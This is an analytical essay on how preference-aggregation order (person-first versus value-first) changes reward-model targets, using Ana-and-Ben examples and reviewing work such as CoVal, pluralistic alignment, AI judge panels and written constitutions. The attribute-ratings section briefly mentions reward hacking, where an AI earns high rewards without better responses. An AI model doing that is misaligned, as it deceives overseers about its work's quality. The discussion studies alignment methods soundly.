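Suppose 60 percent of annotators weight the values as Ana does, with 80 percent on honesty, and 40 percent weight them as Ben does. They compare three responses. The blunt response scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, the gentle one scores 4 and 9, and a vague one scores 4.5 on both. Each response is equally likely to come up, and comparing a response with itself counts as half a win.

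| Response | Ana's judgment | Ben's judgment | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Gentle | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |
| Vague | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.30 |

Sixty percent of annotators prefer the blunt response to each of the others, but the gentle response gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the vague one. Its fitted reward is about 0.3 higher than the blunt response's, so the model predicts that 58 percent of annotators prefer it to the blunt response, although only 40 percent do.

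The winner therefore depends on how many of the candidates are vague responses, even though nobody ranks those first. If they made up less than a fifth of the candidates, the blunt response would win. Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different wordings, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of near-duplicates can change the rewards. A model that tends to produce vague drafts would help the gentle response here, even if no annotator changed their mind.

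Many developers replace split answers with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The blunt response wins two contests, the gentle response one and the vague response none, so the blunt response now comes first. Both methods are person-first and use the same annotators, but they produce different targets.

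Borda scores favor responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. In practice, the reward model's ranking may differ from the Borda ranking, because annotators compare only a tiny fraction of possible responses and the model extrapolates to the rest.

This design avoids the covariance gap because each person's weights and scores stay together until that person chooses. But if Ana and Ben choose the same response for conflicting reasons, the data look the same as if they had agreed about everything.

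### Attribute ratings

A developer can instead ask people to rate each response on several attributes and train a model to predict the ratings. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and recorded scores on each attribute. If the data list several people's ratings of a response separately, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. If the dataset has already combined the ratings, the model learns to predict the combined scores. In both cases, different people's ratings on each attribute are combined before the attributes are weighed against each other, so the design is value-first.

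In the example where Ana and Ben preferred response X for opposite reasons, Ana rated it 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, while Ben rated it 2 for honesty and 8 for kindness. A model trained on their ratings learns to predict 5 for each attribute, as it would for a response that both of them rated 5 on both attributes. The two responses then get the same overall score, however the attributes are weighted.

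Zhang and colleagues train one network with two outputs. The first learns from overall comparisons, and the second learns scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity from the HelpSteer2 dataset. One version of their model averages the first output with the mean of the attribute scores, which mixes a person-first score with a value-first one. These can conflict, as in the example where Ana and Ben both preferred X to Y by 6.8 to 6, but separate averages favored Y by 6 to 5. The first output would then favor X and the second Y, and the result would depend on the two outputs' scales.

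They also prove that a high score on the first output guarantees a minimum average score on the attributes. The proof assumes that the two kinds of score are positively related across the data. Even then, Y can have a higher actual average than X when X has the higher guaranteed minimum, so the theorem doesn't show that the orders agree.

The researchers tested the two-output network on prompts unlike those in the training data. It was better than several alternatives at resisting reward hacking, in which an AI earns high rewards without giving better responses. But they measured quality with a larger reward model trained on general human preferences, so the experiment shows that attribute ratings can help predict overall preferences. It can't show that a value-first target is better.

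Averaging ratings also gives more influence to people who use more of the scale. If Ana's honesty scores run from 0 to 10 and Ben's only from 4 to 6, Ana's score can shift their average by up to 5 points and Ben's by only 1. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this by estimating a slope and an offset for each rater, and pulling the estimates toward the overall average when a rater has given few ratings. For 1,394 people who scored responses from 0 to 100, the typical error in predicting a person's scores fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Demographic traits explained very little of the differences between raters, so a developer can't make the correction by adjusting for age or region.

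With one shared reward, the correction can't change the group's ranking as long as the slopes are positive, because everyone's corrected score rises with that reward. The correction can change the ranking when there are several attributes. If raters stretch the honesty scale more than the kindness scale, the average slopes give extra weight to honesty. Raj notes that differences in how people use the scale distort sums across attributes.

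### Criteria written by a crowd

CoVal, OpenAI's dataset of crowd-written criteria, uses ratings that are closer to value weights than to scores. Hitzig and colleagues asked about 1,000 participants to rate possible criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10. A positive rating means the response should do what the criterion describes, a negative one means it should avoid it, and the size shows how much the participant cares. Participants rated six criteria supplied by the researchers and could add their own, which other participants didn't see.

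The researchers score a response by adding up the points for each criterion it meets and dividing the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion's points are its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This method is value-first because it averages people's ratings within each criterion before adding across criteria.

The fourth root makes the order matter. Suppose 16 people give an average rating of 4 to "point out errors in the plan," and one of them adds "mention local taxes" and rates it 9. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the first criterion contributes 4 × 2 = 8, while the second contributes 9 × 1 = 9. A response that only mentions taxes therefore scores higher than one that only points out errors. The person-first order would add up each person's ratings and then average across people. If unrated criteria count as 0, the response about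 errors gets 4 and the one about taxes gets about 0.6. Neither method treats missing ratings neutrally, since the other 15 people might have cared about taxes if they had seen the criterion.

Averaging within each criterion can also produce inconsistent requirements, as majority votes on separate issues can. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, two criteria with positive average ratings conflicted. One was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and the other was that it should include relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core, a shorter version of the dataset, avoids such conflicts by keeping at most four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt, and it kept neither of these two. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

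The researchers tested the scores on new responses to 140 prompts, with 982 people ranking three responses to each prompt. They averaged the positions that people gave each response, which is a person-first method. The value-first scores put about 75 percent of pairs in the same order as this crowd ranking. The disagreement on the remaining quarter can't be attributed to the order of combination, because the ratings and rankings concerned different responses and came partly from different people, and the criteria may have missed things that people cared about.

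### Different formulas for different groups

The blunt and gentle responses were easier to analyze than X because Ana and Ben agreed on their scores. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, make the same assumption for groups of users. If *r*ₖ is a response's score on value *k*, group *n* judges the response by

(Σₖ αₙₖ *r*ₖ^*p*ₙ)^(1/*p*ₙ), with *p*ₙ ≤ 1.

This is a weighted power mean, and each group has its own weights αₙₖ and power *p*ₙ. A power of 1 gives a weighted average, and as the power approaches negative infinity, the mean approaches the lowest score. Each group also has a threshold, and its target set is every combination of scores whose mean reaches that threshold.

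Xiong and Singh consider two ways to combine the groups. The first, consensus, chooses the model whose scores are closest to the region where all the target sets overlap. The second minimizes

(Σₙ ζₙ *d*ₙ^(2*q*))^(1/*q*), with *q* ≥ 1,

where *d*ₙ is the distance to group *n*'s target set and ζₙ is the group's weight. A higher *q* puts more emphasis on the group furthest from its target. Both methods are person-first, with groups in place of people.

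Combining the groups on each value first would change nothing by itself, since they already agree on the scores. The developer would still need a single formula for weighing the values, and that formula can change the result. Suppose Ana and Ben have their usual 80–20 weights, a power of 1 and a threshold of 5. The developer compares the blunt response with a plain one that scores 4.8 on both values.

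| Response | Ana | Ben | With averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Plain | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

When the weights are averaged, the blunt response meets the threshold and the plain one doesn't. In the person-first order, the blunt response misses Ben's threshold by one point, while the plain one misses each person's by only 0.2, so both of Xiong and Singh's methods rank the plain response higher. If the group added Ana's and Ben's judgments instead, the blunt response would win in both orders. The conflict therefore comes from penalizing shortfalls.

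If groups also differ in their powers, averaging the weights is not enough. Suppose Ana takes the plain average of the two values and Ben takes the minimum. For a response that scores 9 and 1, Ana's judgment is 5 and Ben's is 1. Their average is 3, which is also the geometric mean of 9 and 1. But for a response that scores 4 and 1, their judgments are 2.5 and 1, which average 1.75, while the geometric mean is 2. No single power mean matches their averaged judgments for every response.

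Thresholds also require a fixed zero, which comparisons don't determine. This is why Shirali and colleagues' result favored weighted sums. Xiong and Singh fix the zero by assuming some known baseline model has the same known average reward on every value.

Their method also applies each group's formula to the model's average scores rather than to each response. Suppose a model gives an honest but unkind response half the time (9 for honesty, 1 for kindness) and a kind but dishonest one the other half (1 for honesty, 9 for kindness). It averages 5 on both values. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the original model, it would satisfy a group that demands at least 4 on each value, even though no single response meets that minimum.

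To learn a group's weights, Xiong and Singh suggest asking its members which value differs most between two responses. In their formula, members are more likely to name a value if the group gives it more weight or if the shared scores differ more on it. If Ben often names honesty because he sees dishonesty that others miss, the formula will wrongly count his unusual scores as a high weight on honesty.

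The researchers tested the consensus method on a version of the Llama 2 language model with two simulated groups. One group's formula used a power of 0.5 and the other's used the minimum. The values were harmlessness and either humor or helpfulness. In 7 of 10 settings, the method ended up closer to the shared target than an alternative that maximized the lowest reward. But when harmlessness and humor had equal weight, it was farther from the target than the alternative, at a distance of 0.71 compared with 0.43. The researchers chose both groups' formulas and didn't try combining in the other order, so the experiment tests how well the method reaches a target that someone has already chosen.

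### A jury of personal reward models

Training a full reward model for every user would be expensive. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, starts from a small set of reward functions that everyone shares. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions, so adding someone new requires learning only a few weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to learn them. When a user sends a prompt, the assistant writes several candidate responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

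This method is person-first. It combines each person's values with a weighted sum, then takes a vote across people. The vote counts only rankings, so doubling all of Ana's weights has no effect. The developer doesn't need to compare Ana's points with Ben's, but loses any record of how strongly each of them feels.

Suppose Chloe joins Ana and Ben and puts 65 percent of the weight on honesty. She prefers the blunt response to the gentle one by 6.25 to 5.75, and Ana also prefers it, so the blunt response wins the vote 2 to 1. If the developer averages the three people's weights instead, honesty gets 55 percent and the gentle response wins by 6.25 to 5.75. Averaging their overall judgments gives the same result. The two orders agree as long as the group averages, and only the vote overrides Ben's strong preference for the gentle response.

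The learned components don't have to correspond to values that people have names for. If Ana and Ben disagree about how honest a response is, their disagreement may show up as different weights on a component that nobody can interpret. The developer can see how each person voted but may not be able to tell why they voted that way.

Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The components were six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity, and Freedman set their typical weights for each century by hand. Juries of 30 voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. In 7 of the 9 cases where all the jurors came from one century, the four rules usually elected the same response. With mixed juries, they did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule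 usually chose one response, and the other two rules usually chose another.

The simulation suggests that the rule for combining people matters more when people differ more, though three questions and invented voters are weak evidence. It also shows that averaging can hide disagreement. The typical 16th-century traditionalist had a weight of 1.2 on purity, and the typical 21st-century progressive had −0.6. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average is 0.3, which looks like mild support even though the two sharply disagree.

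### Panels of AI judges

Developers also use AI models in place of human raters. The judgment table then has a row for each AI judge and a column for each criterion. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, use three AI models to decide which judgments by other AI models to trust. Each scores a judgment from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as accuracy and logical soundness. One of their methods calculates

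Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σⱼ *v*ⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ,

where *S*ᵢⱼ is judge *i*'s score on criterion *j*, *w*ᵢ is the judge's weight and *v*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. The criterion weights are the same for every judge, so the order makes no difference.

The second method is a majority vote. It accepts a judgment if more than half of the judges give it a weighted total above a threshold, which is 4.5 in the experiments. This method is person-first, and the order matters here. Suppose there are two criteria with equal weights.

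| | Accuracy | Logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Only one judge's total is above 4.5, so the panel rejects the judgment. If the panel voted on each criterion first, the judgment would pass both by 2 to 1. This is the discursive dilemma with AI judges. The weighted sum is 4.33 in either order, which also leads to rejection.

Li and colleagues report that their best version raised the share of accepted judgments that were correct from about 62 to 77 percent. They compare different panels and ways of scoring, but don't try a vote on each criterion.

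A median raises the same problem as a vote. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three AI judges to test how well AI models interview legal clients. The panel's score is the median of the judges' scores, or the mean of two when the third judge comes from the same company as the model being tested. The benchmark then combines some scores, for example by averaging how many relevant facts the model collected and how many of the right questions it asked.

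Suppose three judges score an interview on facts and questions. The first gives it 0.9 for facts and 0.3 for questions, the second gives it 0.3 and 0.9, and the third gives it 0.9 for both. The person-first order averages each judge's scores to get 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, then takes the median, which is 0.6. The value-first order takes the median for each measure, which is 0.9 for both, so the final score is also 0.9. If every judge scores a second interview 0.65 on both measures, the first interview loses to it in the person-first order and beats it in the value-first order. With the mean instead of the median, the first interview gets 0.7 in both orders.

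The benchmark uses the median on the grounds that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't move it far. A check replaced the median with the mean. For the combined scores, this check calculated each judge's own combined score first, and the result moved by about 0.04 on average. The check changed the rule for combining judges but kept the same order.

### Written principles

A developer can also combine people's views into a text before training begins. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that gathers public views through Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements, and turns them into a list of principles called a constitution. The developer then trains a language model to follow the constitution.

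The public part of this process is value-first. People vote on each statement separately, and somebody else has to decide what to do when two principles conflict. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining preferences, and that applying it still requires discretion. Ana and Ben might both vote for principles of honesty and kindness, even though one puts 80 percent of the weight on honesty and the other puts 80 percent on kindness. Their votes don't include these weights, so the trade-off has to be settled during training without their input.

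OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec instead had participants rank four complete responses to each prompt, so each person's ranking already combined the values. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and AI models proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

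Turning rankings into rules loses information. The researchers had to guess which general rule would explain a set of choices, and they did not check the final proposals with participants. They also concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared, so the results show less about how to settle real conflicts. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged differences in behavior in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles. Although the process began with person-first judgments, the company still had to balance the principles itself.

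The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 likewise sets the priorities among values before any user's weights enter. Ben's strong preference for kindness can then affect a response only where the constitution allows it. Because the value weights are chosen without asking users, there are no users' weights to combine, which avoids conflicts between the orders.

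### A test of both orders

None of these studies trains or scores a reward model on the same data in both orders. CoVal comes closest, but it compares value-first scores with rankings from a separate exercise. The examples with Ana and Ben show that the order can reverse a choice, but not how often this happens with real users.

To measure how often the order matters, a developer would need a group of people to score the same responses on each value, say how much each value matters to them, and rank the responses overall. The developer could then calculate the result of each order for every pair of responses and report the flip rate, which is the share of pairs that the two orders rank differently.

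For plain averages, the covariance formula shows when a pair flips. Let *G* be X's lead over Y when the developer averages weights and scores separately, and let *C*(X) be the sum of the covariances between people's weights and scores for X. X's lead in the person-first order is then

*G* + *C*(X) − *C*(Y).

The pair flips if adding the difference in covariance to *G* gives a number with the opposite sign to *G*. In the example where Ana and Ben both preferred X, *G* was −1 and the difference in covariance was 1.8, so X's lead changed from −1 to 0.8. The developer should also calculate the flip rate for other rules, such as the minimum and the median, because the order of combining can affect each rule differently, and each can give different results from averaging.

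Some pairs would flip by chance, especially when the two responses are nearly tied. To check for this, the developer could randomly shuffle the weights among the raters while leaving their scores alone. This breaks any real link between what people care about and how they score. If the flip rate stays the same after shuffling, the flips are probably noise. The developer could also repeat the analysis after correcting for how each rater uses the scale, as Raj does.

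Two methods can be about equally accurate and still have a high flip rate. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining scores on different criteria. With one AI judge, a single weighted sum picked the better of two responses 73.2 percent of the time, and combining related criteria first did so 72.6 percent of the time. They conclude that the method of combining scores matters little. But two methods with these accuracies could disagree on anywhere from less than 1 percent to 54 percent of pairs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

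CoVal's original study could support part of the test. The same people ranked four responses to each prompt and rated six criteria that everyone saw. The 986 prompts give 5,916 pairs of responses, six per prompt. Someone would first have to label which responses meet which criteria. If the same labels are used for everyone, plain averaging must give the same ranking whether people or values are combined first. Only other rules, such as a majority vote, could rank a pair differently in the two orders. Measuring the covariance gap would require asking each participant whether each response meets each criterion.

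The overall rankings provide a further check. If Ana's stated weights and scores don't predict her own rankings, a weighted sum is a poor description of how she judges responses. A high flip rate would then be weak evidence about the effect of order, because the calculation would already be wrong for Ana alone, before her scores were combined with anyone else's.

The last step would be to train one assistant on each target and compare them. If the developer only asks new raters which assistant they prefer, each rater will weigh the values in their head, which favors the person-first target. The raters should therefore also score both assistants on honesty and on kindness, and the developer should publish those results separately.

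## Arguments for people first, for values first, and for keeping both

A developer who measured the flip rate would know how often the order matters, but would still have to choose which order to follow when the two disagree. Economists face the same choice when they measure inequality in several things at once, such as income, health and education. *From unidimensional to multidimensional inequality* (Andreoli and Zoli, 2020) reviews this research, including the conditions under which the two orders are consistent. In a commentary on the review, Bosmans says that the two orders are usually not equally relevant and usually need not agree.

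### The case for people first

Welfare economists normally work out how well off each person is from everything that person has, and only then compare people. Bosmans thinks this order is also right for inequality, because we care about inequality between people, whose well-being depends on several things, and not about how spread out the numbers in a table are. On this view, Ana's 1 for kindness matters because of what the response does for her overall, and she may have found the same response very honest.

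This argument works best when a response affects only the person who receives it. If Ana shows investors the assistant's opinion of her business plan, the honesty of that opinion also matters to people who never rated it. The developer could add rows for the investors, since their losses fall on particular people. But someone who thinks deception is wrong even when it harms nobody can't express that by adding rows. Bosmans's argument is about well-being, so it leaves open whether an assistant should respect some values for other reasons.

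The case for people first also assumes that people may trade off values in their own way. This modest-sounding assumption conflicts with two other ideas that many people find attractive. Suppose an assistant gives Ana and Ben different responses, and they agree on how honest and how kind each response is. They keep their 80–20 weights, with Ana favoring honesty and Ben kindness. The table lists four possible situations, with the honesty score first in each pair.

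| Situation | Ana's response | Ana overall | Ben's response | Ben overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 1 | 6.6 | 9, 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 8.5, 1.5 | 7.1 | 8.5, 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 7.5, 5.5 | 7.1 | 0.5, 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 7, 5 | 6.6 | 1, 4 | 3.4 |

The first idea is the dominance principle, which says that a person who does better on every value is better off overall. In situation 1, Ben does better than Ana on both values. In situation 4, Ana does better than Ben on both. Yet Ana is indifferent between her responses in situations 1 and 4, and Ben is indifferent between his. If we respect their trade-offs, each person is equally well off in both situations, so we can't say that Ben is better off than Ana in situation 1 and worse off than her in situation 4. Rescaling their overall scores doesn't help, because the argument uses only what each person is indifferent between. *What if we voted on the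 weights of a multidimensional well-being index?* (Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt, 2011) describes this as a choice between paternalism and giving up the dominance principle.

The second idea is that narrowing the gap between two people is an improvement when one of them is ahead on everything. Moving from situation 1 to situation 2 takes half a point on each value from Ben, who is ahead, and gives it to Ana. Moving from 3 to 4 takes half a point on each value from Ana, who is now ahead, and gives it to Ben. So 2 should be better than 1, and 4 better than 3. But Ana and Ben are both indifferent between 2 and 3, and between 4 and 1. A group that accepts this idea and also follows their indifference would have to rank situation 1 above itself.

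According to *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, this kind of clash with the Pareto principle arises when people's preferences differ even slightly. If everyone has the same preferences, many results about inequality in a single good carry over to several goods.

A defender of people first can accept this result. Ana hardly minds an unkind response, so it is odd to call it progress when Ben gives up kindness for her sake. But the position has further consequences. In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet find that when there are several goods and the group respects each person's preferences, even a minimal concern for inequality implies absolute priority for the worst off. A developer who wanted only a mild preference for equality might not accept this.

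### Shared weights and who counts as worst off

A developer can avoid these conflicts by using the same value weights for everyone. Decancq and colleagues do this and test how much the choice of weights matters. They use a survey of 1,552 people in Flanders, in northern Belgium, who rated their own situation on nine dimensions, including health, education, income, work and personal relationships. The respondents also rated how important each dimension was to them.

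The researchers calculated each person's well-being as a weighted average of nine dimensions, using nine sets of weights. One set weighted the dimensions equally. Another gave a third of the weight each to health, education and living standards, as some United Nations indices do. Others gave more weight to dimensions on which few people did badly, or to those that best predicted life satisfaction. The researchers counted people as worst off if their well-being was below 60 percent of the median.

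Of all the people studied, 13.7 percent were among the worst off under at least one of the nine sets of weights, but only 1.2 percent were under all nine. So for more than nine in ten of the people who were ever in this group, being in it depended on the weights. All nine sets were applied in person-first order, so choosing that order does not by itself determine who is worst off. An AI developer trying to find the users an assistant serves worst has the same problem, unless the developer uses each person's own weights.

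Decancq and colleagues then simulated a vote on the nine sets of weights. For every pair of dimensions, they checked whether a set of weights ranked the two as the respondent did. Average agreement ranged from 24 percent for equal weights to 40 percent for weights that predicted how people saw their opportunities in life. The researchers conclude that shared weights are quite paternalistic and that equal weights are the hardest to justify.

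The second conclusion depends on how they count ties. Equal weights match a respondent's view only when the respondent rates two dimensions as equally important, so the 24 percent is the share of tied pairs. Weights without ties can match at most the other 76 percent. The weights that favor dimensions on which few people do badly have no ties and matched 38 percent, half of the pairs they could have matched. A random ranking of the dimensions would do about as well. This supports the concern about paternalism, but it doesn't show that equal weights are worse than the others.

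### The case for values first

The most practical argument for values first is the lack of matched data. Pattanaik and Xu explain that applied researchers often use the column-first approach for this reason. Bosmans accepts the approach in this case, but only as a compromise. The ideal is still to put people first, and the question is how close researchers can get to it with the available data.

Pattanaik and colleagues prove that something important is always missing. They consider three properties a group's result might have:

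- It stays the same if two people exchange all their scores.
- It sometimes changes if two people exchange their scores on one value only.
- It improves whenever the group score on one value improves and no other group score gets worse.

No value-first rule has all three properties. Suppose the overall result changes when Ana and Ben exchange their kindness scores. Their honesty scores haven't changed, so the group's kindness score must have. Now suppose Ana and Ben have the same honesty score and make the same exchange. The group's kindness score still changes, so by the third property the overall result must change too. But since their honesty scores are equal, Ana and Ben have now exchanged all their scores, which by the first property can't change the overall result.

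This goes further than the tie between tables P and Q, because it doesn't assume that the group ignores names within each column. For instance, it covers a group that gives Ana more say about kindness, as long as the overall result treats people alike.

Pattanaik and colleagues defend the second property with an example about food and shelter. Exposure to cold does more damage to people who are badly nourished, so it is worse for one person to lack both than for two people to lack one each. It is less clear which is worse when goods are useful only together, since spreading the shortages could leave nobody with a useful combination. Honesty and kindness may be such goods if kindness is worth little in a dishonest response. Even then, it matters who gets which scores, and a value-first rule with the other two properties can't take that into account.

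The remedy is to collect all the scores from the same people. This may be expensive for a government that relies on separate health and education surveys, but an AI developer who designs the rating form can ask each rater about both values. The argument from missing data is therefore weak for new datasets.

Another argument for values first is that people can debate and audit each value in public. A developer could publish a group score of 7 for honesty and 5 for kindness, with weights of 60 and 40 percent, and critics could challenge any of these numbers. Millions of personal weights would be harder to inspect than these two shared ones. In *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, Decancq and Lugo argue that weights should be explicit so that the public can debate them, but also that they should respect people's own preferences.

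Bosmans has a good reply to part of this argument. A dashboard that lists a score for each value is useful because it doesn't summarize too much, and that gives no reason to combine the scores into one. A developer can publish the group's honesty score and still train the assistant on a person-first target. The public would then know how honest people find the assistant, though not exactly how the target trades honesty against kindness.

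Expertise can also differ by value. A doctor can judge whether medical advice is accurate, while the patient is a better judge of whether it is kind. This is a good reason to let different people fill in different columns. Groups can also reach the truth more often by voting on premises when the questions are factual. But neither point requires the value-first order. The developer can copy the doctor's accuracy score into every patient's row and let each patient weigh it against their own kindness score. The doctor's expertise on accuracy also doesn't extend to how much accuracy should count against kindness.

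The choice of order may also depend on whether the group is supposed to act as a unit. In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare criteria and options to work out their priorities. *Aggregating individual judgments and priorities with the analytic hierarchy process* recommends pooling people's separate judgments if the group acts as a unit, and pooling each person's finished priorities if the members act as individuals. A company's board deciding what its assistant should stand for is closer to a unit. The assistant's users mostly don't know each other and have never agreed to decide anything together, which favors putting people first.

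### Whether the two orders should agree

Bosmans thinks it is fair to demand the same answer from both orders only when they are meant to answer the same question. They are when the columns are uncertain outcomes. Only one outcome will happen, so the ex ante and ex post approaches are both ways to judge how people fare under risk. They also are when a researcher uses the value-first order as a substitute for missing data, because the size of the disagreement between the two orders shows how good the substitute is.

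A response can be judged on honesty and kindness at the same time. The value-first order measures how honest and how kind the group finds a response, while the person-first order measures how good people find it overall. These measures can favor different responses without contradiction, just as a restaurant can have the highest average ratings for both food and service without being anybody's favorite.

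Bosmans adds that requiring the two orders to agree unduly restricts the ethical positions one can hold. For example, a developer may want to protect whoever likes a response least, while letting each person's high score on one value offset a low score on another. The two orders disagree under this rule, as the earlier example with the minimum showed, so anyone who required agreement would have to reject the rule on formal grounds alone.

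If Bosmans is right, the results of Harsanyi, Diamond and Mongin can't be applied to values simply by relabeling the columns. The mathematics still holds for any table of numbers that meets its conditions, but the reasons for accepting those conditions for people may not apply to values.

| Result | What survives as mathematics | What needs a new argument |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi, with Mongin and Pivato's extension | Trade-offs that are independent along rows and columns lead to a sum over cells | That trade-offs between people on one value should ignore the other values |
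| Diamond | Rules that ignore names within columns can't separate P from Q | That Q is worse than P |
| Mongin | Averaging weights and scores separately leaves out their covariance | That agreement for conflicting reasons shouldn't count |

Harsanyi's argument relies on independence. The usual defense of independence is that heads and tails never happen together, so what happens on heads can't affect how good the result is on tails. This defense doesn't support adding up a person's scores across values, because values do occur together, and honesty can affect how much kindness is worth. It still supports adding up people's overall utilities, since an assistant that picks its responses partly at random creates real lotteries.

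Diamond's objection was about chances, and table P involves none. The preference for P over Q is easier to defend than Diamond's preference for the toss, because P leaves both people with something. Nobody here could play the role of Fleurbaey's adviser, who knows how the coin will land, because there is no hidden fact about which of the two columns is the real one.

Mongin's worry about spurious unanimity is also weaker for values, because Ana and Ben can agree on a response for different reasons without either being mistaken.

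People who rate a response for honesty and kindness usually think both matter. The parallel would be closer if the columns instead stood for rival theories about what makes a response good, only one of which could be correct. Ana's weight on honesty would then be her probability that honesty is what matters, and it would make more sense to require both orders to give the same result.

### Several reward models instead of one

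Some researchers try to avoid choosing an order by keeping more of the information in the table. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims for a model: presenting a range of views, following a particular view when asked, and giving each answer as often as people do. They also note that combining preferences into one target is useful when a system must choose an action.

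We can test these designs on a decision that affects several people at once. Suppose a company's assistant has to send the same notice about job cuts to the whole staff, including Ana and Ben, so it can't give Ana a blunt version and Ben a gentle one.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight *q* of the reward models that score the first response higher equals the share *p* of people who prefer it. The error is the average of (*q* − *p*)² over all pairs.

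If 70 percent of people prefer the blunt response to the gentle one, a single reward model that ranks the blunt response first corresponds to 100 percent of people preferring it, so its error on this pair is 0.3² = 0.09. Two reward models that disagree, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, have no error on this pair. The researchers prove that reaching an average error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε reward models, however many people there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so they train the models one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones.

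They tested this on four datasets, three with human ratings and one with scores from other models. For each one, they used eight reward models built on a version of Llama 3. On new prompts, two to four of these models together were enough to get a lower error than the best possible single ranking. Adding more models helped less after about six.

This shows that a few rankings can reflect disagreement better than one. But the comparison somewhat favors using several rankings, because it treats a single reward model as all or nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single reward model also predicts what share of people will prefer each response, and it could predict 70 percent here.

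The training data don't record who made which comparison, so the reward models don't correspond to Ana, Ben or any known group. The models also match only how people split on pairs of responses. Suppose half of the people rank three responses as blunt, gentle, plain, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody's favorite is the gentle response. If half instead ranked them gentle, blunt, plain and the rest did the reverse, every pair would still split evenly, but nobody's favorite would be the blunt response. A calibrated set of reward models could reflect either group.

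Matching the whole population can also hide errors about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of the same size prefer an option. A model that swaps the two groups' views is wrong about both but still correctly predicts that half of all people prefer the option.

The researchers describe three ways to use the set. The assistant can show several responses or merge them into one, pick the reward model that suits the user, or choose one at random in proportion to its weight. For the notice about job cuts, showing several versions only postpones the choice, merging them requires a rule for what to keep, and picking one model requires deciding whose views it should suit.

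Random choice can be a poor rule. Suppose Ana's favorite notice gives her 9 and Ben 1, Ben's favorite does the reverse, and a compromise gives each 8. If the assistant picks one person's reward model at random and follows it fully, it never sends the compromise, because neither person ranks it first. Ana and Ben can each expect only 5 on average, so both would prefer the compromise.

### A dial for each user

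A developer can instead let users set the value weights. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) studies a method that trains several versions of a model, each with a different balance between two objectives. The user then picks a version.

The researchers first asked when a dial for balancing objectives is necessary. For each pair of objectives, they measured how often the two favored different responses in the training data. They then trained models with different balances and compared them with the starting model. In one dataset with human ratings, every pair included helpfulness.

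| Second objective | Conflict in the data | Balances that improved both |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer responses | 22.6% | One |
| Shorter responses | 77.4% | None |

A dial for length makes more sense than a dial between helpfulness and correctness. The second would offer what Tsoi and Dönmez call a false choice, because one model can improve on both.

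The measurements were less reliable for a second dataset, in which GPT-4 had rated the responses. Helpfulness conflicted with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following in only 16 to 19 percent of cases, yet every trained model did worse on the second objective than the starting model. Many of the models' responses were very long and repetitive. Limiting repetition raised the average scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on both objectives, so the apparent conflict came at least partly from how the models wrote. All these results rest on one training run per setting and on reward-model scores, so they support checking a dial's effects more strongly than they support any particular conflict rate.

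Training a version for every setting would be expensive. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, blending the two nearest versions usually came closer to a model trained for the exact setting than using only the nearest one, but neither method matched it reliably.

A dial also leaves out each person's own scores from the table. The user chooses the weights, but the score on each value comes from a model that everyone shares. In the earlier example, where Ana and Ben both preferred X for opposite reasons, Ana could tell the assistant that she cares about honesty, but not that she finds X honest. If the shared models learned the average scores, they would give X 5 and Y 6 on both values, so X would lose at every setting of the dial.

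For the notice about job cuts, the company would need one setting. It could average everyone's settings, so that Ana's 80 percent on honesty and Ben's 20 percent give 50 percent. But if Ana expects this, she can ask for 100 percent and move the result to 60 percent. The company could instead take a vote or let the managers decide, but these are also rules for combining people.

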